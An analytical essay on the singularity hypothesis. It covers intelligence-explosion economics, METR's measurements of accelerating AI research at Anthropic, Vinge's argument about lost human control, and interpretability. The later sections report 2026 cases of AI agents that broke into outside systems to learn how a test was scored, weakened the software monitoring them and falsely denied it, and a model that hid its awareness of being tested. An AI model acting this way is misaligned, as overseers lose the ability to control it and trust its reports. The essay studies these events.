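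Walsh considered this one of the weakest points in the case. He argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but no speech recogniser had ever improved deep learning. People had made every such improvement through hard work. This was accurate in 2016 but is much less so now, because language models can write programs and AI research is largely writing and running programs. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, that several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code. They add that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

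Walsh also asked why human intelligence, one point on a range that runs from cockroach to mouse to person, should be the tipping point. It need not be. Chalmers himself remarks that the loop could begin with a less intelligent system, as long as it was good at making better ones. Because the ability that matters is skill at AI research, a machine passing human level in general is weak evidence that the loop has begun.

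### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends most on its last step, from AI+ to superintelligence. That step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows 117-fold over fifty generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, even infinitely many generations raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent in total.

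In defence of the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed fairly little, he says, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this comparison. First, it is drawn from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long run. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and the machines Turing designed could not design anything.

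Both criticisms succeed against the example. Chalmers gives a better defence elsewhere in his paper that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires only an ability that helps whatever has it build systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and things people care about. He suggests programming as the ability. The thesis also needs to hold only for enough generations to produce systems far more capable than people.

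Thorstad argues that growth of this kind is rare and tends to stop. Good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Physical limits rule out some improvements, and a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs only ten times faster.

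He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities engineers know how to increase. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in rating. The transistor example is a good reply to anyone who infers intelligence from hardware, but the chess example is weaker because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points always means odds of ten to one, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating the same opponent. Walsh's complaint that the shape of the curve depends on the scale therefore applies to sceptics too.

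Walsh adds that intelligence may have limits, and that there are problems no algorithm can solve, however fast the machine. Chalmers accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to think that evolution happened to stop just short of them. He seems right, since growth that ended well above human level would still count as an intelligence explosion.

### Other things that could stop it

People care about an explosion in programming ability mainly because of what might come with it, such as new science, new weapons or an end to poverty. Chalmers calls a failure of that link a "correlation obstacle". Tamay Besiroglu, who led the correction of the Chinchilla formula and later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, doubts the link. In the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, he says that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower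 explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, law, finance and cities. He still expects explosive economic growth, but objects to the idea that intelligence alone would drive it.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a decision to stop. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power would then succeed first. Events in 2026 gave both views some support. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

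### The returns model

Thorstad's semiconductor figures show why the growing difficulty of finding new ideas does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Chips still improved on schedule because companies put far more people and money into the research. When AI does the research, each improvement in the AI also enlarges the research workforce. An explosion requires that workforce to grow faster than the problems get harder.

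Economists summarize this contest with a single number, r, which is how many times AI capability doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Capability usually means software efficiency, or how much useful work the AI does on a given set of chips.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. To double capability, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is now twice as capable and does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

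2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | the same | 10 years | no finite time |
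| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 53 years | no finite time |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio and their sum is finite, as with von Foerster's population. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing unless people add more chips or researchers. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so an r of 1.2 must fall before the date when the model reaches infinity. Ten doublings is already a thousandfold gain, so the explosion could be over long before that limit matters.

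Even with r below 1, handing research to AI could produce a large initial speedup. If automation multiplied the research force by ten overnight, the next doubling would come ten times sooner, and progress would slow only after that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automation will make AI progress much faster than it is today, and separately examines whether progress would keep accelerating.

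To estimate r, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If efficiency doubled six times while total effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2. In later work that year, its researchers used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with 1.2 in the middle, so the data are consistent with either a slowdown or a very fast explosion. The number of researchers is also a poor measure of effort. Laboratories acquired far more computing power over the same years, and if some of the progress came from that, the estimate attributes too much of it to researchers.

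### Chips, slow experiments and unfinished automation

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If AI suddenly supplied a million extra researchers, they would have to share the existing chips. Epoch AI's essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives this dependence on computing power, along with new ideas becoming harder to find, as a main reason experts disagree so widely about how quickly AI could improve itself.

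*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how much AI research depends on computing power. It shows that an explosion can happen only if AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find and if thinking can substitute for computing power. For example, a laboratory short of chips could reason its way to the best experiment instead of trying twenty. In the paper's baseline model, thinking and computing power substitute well for each other, which allows an explosion. In a second version, which treats experiments at the scale of the newest models as the scarce input, they do not, which rules one out. Both versions use the same historical data on AI companies, so the answer depends on whether tests on small models are a good guide to what will work on large ones.

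Large experiments also take time. If a training run lasts six weeks, successive generations are at least six weeks apart, however fast the AI works. A clever enough researcher could shorten the run or learn more from it, but the formula with r includes no minimum time, so it underestimates how long the late doublings would take.

The formula also assumes that AI does all of the research. Thorstad's arithmetic about the last tenth applies here, since a company in which people still do a tenth of the work gains at most a tenfold speed-up, and probably much less if the remaining tasks are the hardest. As AI takes over more tasks, on the other hand, the limit rises. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), build a model in which progress in one field, such as chip design, makes research in others more productive. In their model,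 automating research can offset the growing difficulty of ideas, and growth can become explosive through links between fields. (A Transformer article adds another possible brake, a shortage of data for skills that no program can check.)

In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model of self-improvement to recent figures. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they accept that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Their result is evidence against an explosion only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than AI's contribution to finding them, and until recently that contribution was too small to measure.

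### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely used measure of how much work AI can do alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate fell as the time people needed rose. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50 per cent.

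METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had also put the pace at tenfold a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, on the reasoning that companies were getting a temporary boost from spending more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. The pace had not slowed by November.

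The estimates for the best models are noisy because few tasks are long enough to test them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and warns that some of the apparent acceleration may be an artefact. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks can all be scored automatically, that none involves working with other people, and that few penalise mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own network. These faults make the horizon a bad guide to which jobs AI can do, but they matter less for the trend if they affect old and new models alike.

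### METR's report on Anthropic

A company's own records are better evidence about AI research than any benchmark. Anthropic let METR examine some of its records between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and interviews with researchers.

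Anthropic combines many test results into one index of capability. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that estimate is right, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7 times.

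Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate in informal polls on the company's messaging system, saying that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR (2026) had criticised a similar staff survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Exaggeration may explain part of the gap between 12 and 1.7, but a bottleneck would also produce such a gap, since a researcher who writes code twelve times faster still waits for the same training run.

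The report has serious weaknesses. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He may be right, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement on the 80 per cent.

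Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The finding also depends on models the public has not seen. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

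Other critics say money is a better explanation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the view that Anthropic's progress has followed its spending on computing power, which grew even faster. Garicano and Imas also find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. When METR ruled out compute, it excluded only spending on training runs, not spending on computing power for experiments or for running thousands of AI assistants. If Anthropic's AI researchers are productive because the company pays for so many of them, both explanations are partly true.

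According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in the report's favour. Thezvi also says that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had little reason to want the finding, since its safety policy requires stricter precautions once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said that it had not reached that point, but just before METR's report appeared, it told investors that it might do so imminently.

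### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who made early and accurate forecasts about cheap solar power, expects AI to improve very fast but without a runaway feedback loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

His main evidence comes from OpenAI, which published how often its models completed real research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, they succeeded 86 per cent of the time. If a five-hour project consists of twenty such tasks, each with an independent 86 per cent chance of success and no way to repair a failure, AI would finish the project alone about 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's chart showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research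 tasks and completing none fully on its own.

Naam returned to the subject with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). At a success rate of 80 per cent, AI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark trends implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. He also found that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict, which is harder to explain.

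Naam's figures and METR's are compatible, because a laboratory can double its pace even with assistants that need correcting every 15 minutes. METR also found that Anthropic's research advances mainly through people working with AI assistants, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Naam's evidence shows that AI cannot yet improve AI without human help, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen once it can.

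### Patel's case for one

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel published the opposite case on 13 November 2026, the date of von Foerster's doomsday. Buntz quotes him in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, "and possibly only a couple of months".

Patel reasons from progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI went from worse than most people to better than anyone within a few years in every field where a program can check the answers and the AI can practise thousands of times. He argues that AI research shares these features because a researcher can measure whether a new method improves a model.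 It also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and current models excel at both.

Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do some forty to fifty times as much as a human one, because AI already works about ten times faster than a person and would work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. He expects many copies of these researchers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the practice worlds in which AI learns by trial and error.

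The analogy with mathematics is a reasonable basis for predicting that AI will become very good at the thinking part of AI research, but it is less convincing about speed. A proof checker takes seconds, while testing a training method on a large model can take weeks and millions of dollars. Fifty times more thinking would not make that experiment fifty times faster. If small, cheap experiments predict the results of large ones well, Patel's forecast becomes much more plausible. Training environments are a strong example in his favor, since AI can write and test them without waiting for a big training run.

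METR looked for such obstacles and reported no significant limit on algorithms, computing power or data that would halt further acceleration over the next twelve months. It added that it was not confident and that its view had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion too.

### How to tell an explosion from fast, steady growth

A doubling of the pace is compatible with both outcomes. If r is below 1, bringing AI into the laboratory gives a jump in speed that later fades, unless the company keeps adding chips. If r is above 1, more jumps follow. Later doubling times distinguish the two outcomes, provided the number of people and chips stays the same or analysts can subtract its growth. Each doubling takes less time than the one before in an explosion, while in steady growth the doubling time falls once and then stays constant.

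This test needs a suitable measure of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so a bend in the curve may come from the scale. METR's horizon is measured in hours but has a similar problem. An AI that learned to notice and fix all its own mistakes could suddenly handle tasks of any length, and its horizon would rise sharply even though its other abilities had barely changed. A safer measure is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If that halves, efficiency has doubled, whatever scale is used for intelligence.

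The test would take a long time. With r at 1.2, the pace rises by only 12 per cent from one doubling to the next and takes six doublings to become twice as fast. METR's interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to detect a 12 per cent change. With r at 0.7, the next doubling would take about six times as long after six doublings. That slowdown would be easy to see if companies kept their chips and staff constant, but they are adding both as fast as they can. Analysts would therefore need to know how much computing power each laboratory gives to AI-run experiments and how much of its progress comes from AI's ideas. Sarma and colleagues found that no leading laboratory reports either figure systematically.

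## The singularity as a limit to human understanding and control

Machines could pass beyond human understanding or control without an intelligence explosion, by steadily becoming far more capable than people. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay is the classic statement of this idea, although he also expected an explosion.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge's argument begins with how fast different creatures can try things out. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested on living bodies. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals, and people would be as unable to foresee its world as animals are to foresee the human one.

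Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had felt the effect first. Writers who carefully tried to work out the consequences of technology had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to something unknowable within decades. He called this "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge expected humans to lose control of superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines and using only their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner, so that one second for the masters is eleven and a half days for the prisoner. Sooner or later, the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that also let them out. Vinge also doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and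 competition would favour machines without them.

Vinge's comparison of a confined superintelligent machine to a prisoner in a house assumes that the machine wants to escape. He gives little argument for this beyond remarking that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also concedes that speed alone is a poor model of a greater mind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not produce one human insight.

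Vinge expects that minds after the singularity will exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and will copy and merge parts of themselves, so he can't have thought the future entirely unknowable. His comparison with animals also supports the view that it is only partly unknowable. A dog can predict its dinner very well even though it will never foresee a tax return. And while people can't explain taxes to a dog, a machine that has learned human language might be able to explain at least some of its plans to us.

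### Prediction, understanding and control

Vinge's essay runs together three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

- Unpredictability means that people cannot say in advance, accurately enough to be useful, what a machine will do or what will follow from it.
- Opacity means that people can use a machine's results but cannot follow the workings that produce them.
- Loss of control means that people cannot get a machine to do what they want, or cannot stop or correct it when it does something else.

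Familiar things show that none of the three entails another. In each row of the table, people lack exactly one of the three abilities.

| Case | Can people predict it? | Can they understand it? | Can they control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery machine | no | yes | yes |
| Aspirin before 1971 | yes | no | yes |
| A solar eclipse | yes | yes | no |

Nobody can predict which balls a lottery machine will release, but its mechanism is simple and its operators can stop it at any time. Doctors knew what aspirin would do and how much to prescribe for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it acts in the body. Astronomers can explain an eclipse and predict its timing to the second, but they cannot prevent it.

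In practice the three abilities support one another. An engineer who knows how a machine works can often foresee its faults and repair them. Evidence that people have lost one ability is therefore a reason to check the other two more closely, though it doesn't prove that they have lost those as well.

### Why systems trained on large data sets are opaque

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in her paper *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). One is secrecy, which disclosure or an outside audit can deal with. Google, for example, never published the 45 search terms behind its flu estimates, so outsiders could not check the estimates. Another source is lack of skill. Most people cannot read computer code, but education or expert help can make up for this.

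Burrell's remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between how these systems work and how people reason, which neither disclosure nor education removes. Her example is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, one on top of the other. The network combines the brightness of hundreds of pixels, and its intermediate steps need not correspond to loops, strokes or anything else a person would name. An expert with full access to the code would see every number and still not know why the network mistook a particular 8 for a 3.

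Training produces this mismatch because it rewards only accuracy. In the earlier example of flat prices, the system had one adjustable number, which anyone could read as a price per square metre. When a system has billions of such numbers, training adjusts them all together, and nothing favours an arrangement that people can follow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* repeats a common description of language models as "grown, not built".

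Large data sets make AI systems harder to understand and control, because a system can use huge numbers of weak patterns that no person would notice, and nobody can read all the examples it learned from. The training text of Meta's Llama 3 contains about 12 trillion words, which would take a person about 91,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

### Weinberger and Kissinger on lost understanding

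Some writers concluded in the late 2010s that machines were already exceeding human understanding. In an April 2017 essay, which he announced in *Alien knowledge* (2017), the technology writer David Weinberger argued that machine learning was changing what it means to know something. People have always used objects to help them know the world, beginning with notches cut in sticks, but they understood what each notch stood for. They now depend on models that machines generate and that people often cannot check. Philosophers since Plato have usually held that knowing something requires being able to justify it, which nobody can do for the results of a model they cannot check.

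Weinberger did not think this made the results unreliable. *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (Clark, 2017) quotes his remark that machines' justification is alien, but that "'alien' doesn't mean 'wrong'", and that machines may get closer to the truth than people could. In a book excerpt, *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, Weinberger (2019) described the tradeoff as giving up the insistence on always understanding how things happen.

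He may have given up on justification too quickly. People can justify trusting a thermometer by its track record without knowing how it works, and they can do the same for a model. But a track record supports trust only while conditions stay the same, as the failure of Google's flu estimates showed.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, was gloomier in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), which he wrote after hearing a talk about a program that plays the board game Go. He wondered whether people might meet the fate of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He wrote that every civilisation has had some way of explaining the world, such as religion in the Middle Ages and reason in the Enlightenment. He asked what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed people's power to explain the world and societies could no longer interpret it in terms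 meaningful to them.

Kissinger also feared that AI would misread its instructions and that it would change how people think. His example of the second danger was Go, which people had played partly to learn lessons for the rest of life, whereas the program played only to win.

That example conflicts with Kissinger's claim that AI differs from earlier automation because it "establishes its own objectives". The program's designers gave it the objective of winning, and it worked out for itself how to win. A system that reaches a human goal by methods nobody can follow is opaque, but not necessarily out of control. Kissinger's essay is better evidence of how soon statesmen began to worry that people could not understand AI than of any loss of control.

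### Proofs that people can trust but not yet follow

A mathematical result announced in autumn 2026 is a clear case of people knowing something before they understand it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. He published about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets software check an argument step by step, but no ordinary paper. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

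Nobody has to follow a Lean proof to check it. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that does not follow logically. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel would also certify a proof of something else. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library checked both the statement and the logic within a day and declared "full confidence" in the proof. They could know that the theorem is true because they understood the checker and the statement.

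Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported in late November that mathematicians were still working through it. Masullo presumably understood his argument, but nobody else yet knew whether it was right. For most of history, a proof had to both convince and explain, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it.

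People then began to understand the proof better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published one version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge had by then admitted that much of the original was unnecessary and that he had been joking about a 250,000-page paper. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the basic argument in 15 steps. A central idea, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, is to construct mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so proving that it is smaller than that proves it is zero.

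People have still not read many of the proof's details. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Sernau's team stressed that no mathematician had read even the shortened proof in full. Rubinstein's own 265-page account is incomplete. Two longer reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, relied heavily on AI, and people have not fully reviewed them.

The gap between knowing and understanding is therefore real, but in this case it began to narrow within days, and AI did much of the explaining. The number of results could be a bigger obstacle to understanding than their difficulty. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, and mathematicians who need months to understand one long proof cannot absorb hundreds. Few other fields have anything like Lean's kernel to check results.

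Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, but almost nobody expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of experienced forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that any further problem on the same list of million-dollar prize problems would be solved by the end of the year.

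### A chess program that nobody can beat

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, plays chess better than any human. Nobody can reliably predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but everybody can predict that it will win. People outmatched by a machine can therefore still foresee the result, even when they cannot foresee its actions in detail.

The style of DeepMind's Go program was also strange at first. When DeepMind released 55 games that the program had played against itself, experts repeatedly used the word "alien", according to a passage quoted in Wei's *Chasm of comprehension*. Kissinger asked whether such moves were beyond the human brain or whether people could learn them from the machine. People can learn some of them. In a later experiment, researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero and showed them to four chess grandmasters, who all then did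 better on positions that used those ideas.

Control of AlphaZero was never in doubt, because it can only choose chess moves and its goal concerns only the board. Its strength at chess gives it no way to stop a person from switching it off. It is still a tool, even though it outplays everyone who uses it. This is a counterexample to Vinge if he meant that superiority alone stops a machine from being useful as a tool, but he could fairly answer that he meant minds superior at everything. Control gets harder when a system can write programs, use networks and influence people, because those abilities also help it get around restrictions.

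### When AI agents broke their rules

Some AI agents got out of control in 2026, although none was a superintelligence. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that since July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all described models under test that did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some reached the internet and intruded on other people's sites, so far without serious consequences. OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune.

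In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

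These incidents show that control can fail before machines are cleverer than people. An agent needs only to find an opening that its supervisors have overlooked. But in these cases people found out what had happened, stopped it and changed their precautions. Failures that people can discover and repair are much less serious than the runaway "beyond any hope of control" that Vinge predicted. They also give warning of larger failures, provided that the next agents are no better at hiding what they do.

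Companies can also still decide how fast to proceed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its new models by six weeks. He said this arrangement runs until January, that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress, and that no incident prompted the decision. He also moved dozens of employees to safety work, with more than a hundred others to follow.

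### How much of a model researchers can read

To explain why an agent broke its rules, investigators need to know what was happening inside it, which is the subject of a field called interpretability. Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over brain scientists because they can record every artificial neuron in a network exactly and as often as they like, but they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

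Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept. When this failed, many looked for combinations of neurons instead. If neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", then a hundred neurons could represent 4,950 concepts using pairs alone. In 2023 researchers mapped such combinations in a very small model with some success. On real language models, different teams produced conflicting maps of the same system, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

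Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, thinks that researchers gave up too soon on interpreting single neurons. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that in one open language model about 90 per cent of these responses have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model.

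Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that those two percentages come from different measures, so comparing them exaggerates the improvement. He considers the work important but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. Even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how billions of connections between neurons produce a decision.

Another method translates a model's internal state into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal numbers in text and a second copy to recover the numbers from the text alone. The second copy cannot reconstruct the numbers if the description leaves out something important, so training makes the descriptions more informative. When the team used the method to examine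 Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answers. The training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers confirmed such findings by other means.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but that this had proved difficult. The team now gives priority to work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text worked well enough for Anthropic to use them in monitoring its models, but were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had explained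 a similar shift from full reverse-engineering to practical problems.

The change is urgent because developers have so far learned a lot by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and this easier method is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of an earlier model. Partial tools can still help greatly with control, since a monitor that reliably detected deception would be valuable even if nobody could explain the rest of the network. But researchers have not shown that their tools are improving faster than the models are becoming harder to read.

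### Have people ever understood what they rely on?

People have always depended on things that no one fully understands. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, and no economist can trace how a city gets its food. Even before AI arrived, mathematics had largely grown beyond what any one person could understand. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes specialists who can barely follow the summaries of papers in neighbouring fields. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the people who translate mathematics into code to check one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough. They confirmed it after half a year.

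If that is all a limit to understanding means, humanity crossed it long ago and nothing dramatic happened. But somebody understands each part of the airliner, so an investigator can assemble the relevant experts after a crash. Until recently, nobody could say what most parts of a large language model did, and researchers such as Cammarata are trying to change that.

The usual reply to the objection is that an agent pursuing a goal may look for ways round the people who operate it, which an airliner or a power grid doesn't do even when it fails. The agent's opacity then matters far more, because its operators cannot tell whether it behaves well because it has the goal they intended or only because it has had no opportunity to behave otherwise. The 2026 incidents give this reply some support. People had assigned the tasks, but nobody had asked the agents to investigate how they were being scored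 or to weaken their own monitoring.

An entity can pursue its own goals and still be under some human control. Companies and governments pursue goals too, sometimes against the wishes of most of the people in them. People have kept some control over these institutions because they consist of human beings, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign, and who think no faster than the courts and voters who judge them. A large group of AI agents lacks most of these checks. Copies of one model may share faults, and they can act thousands of times before a supervisor has read the first report.

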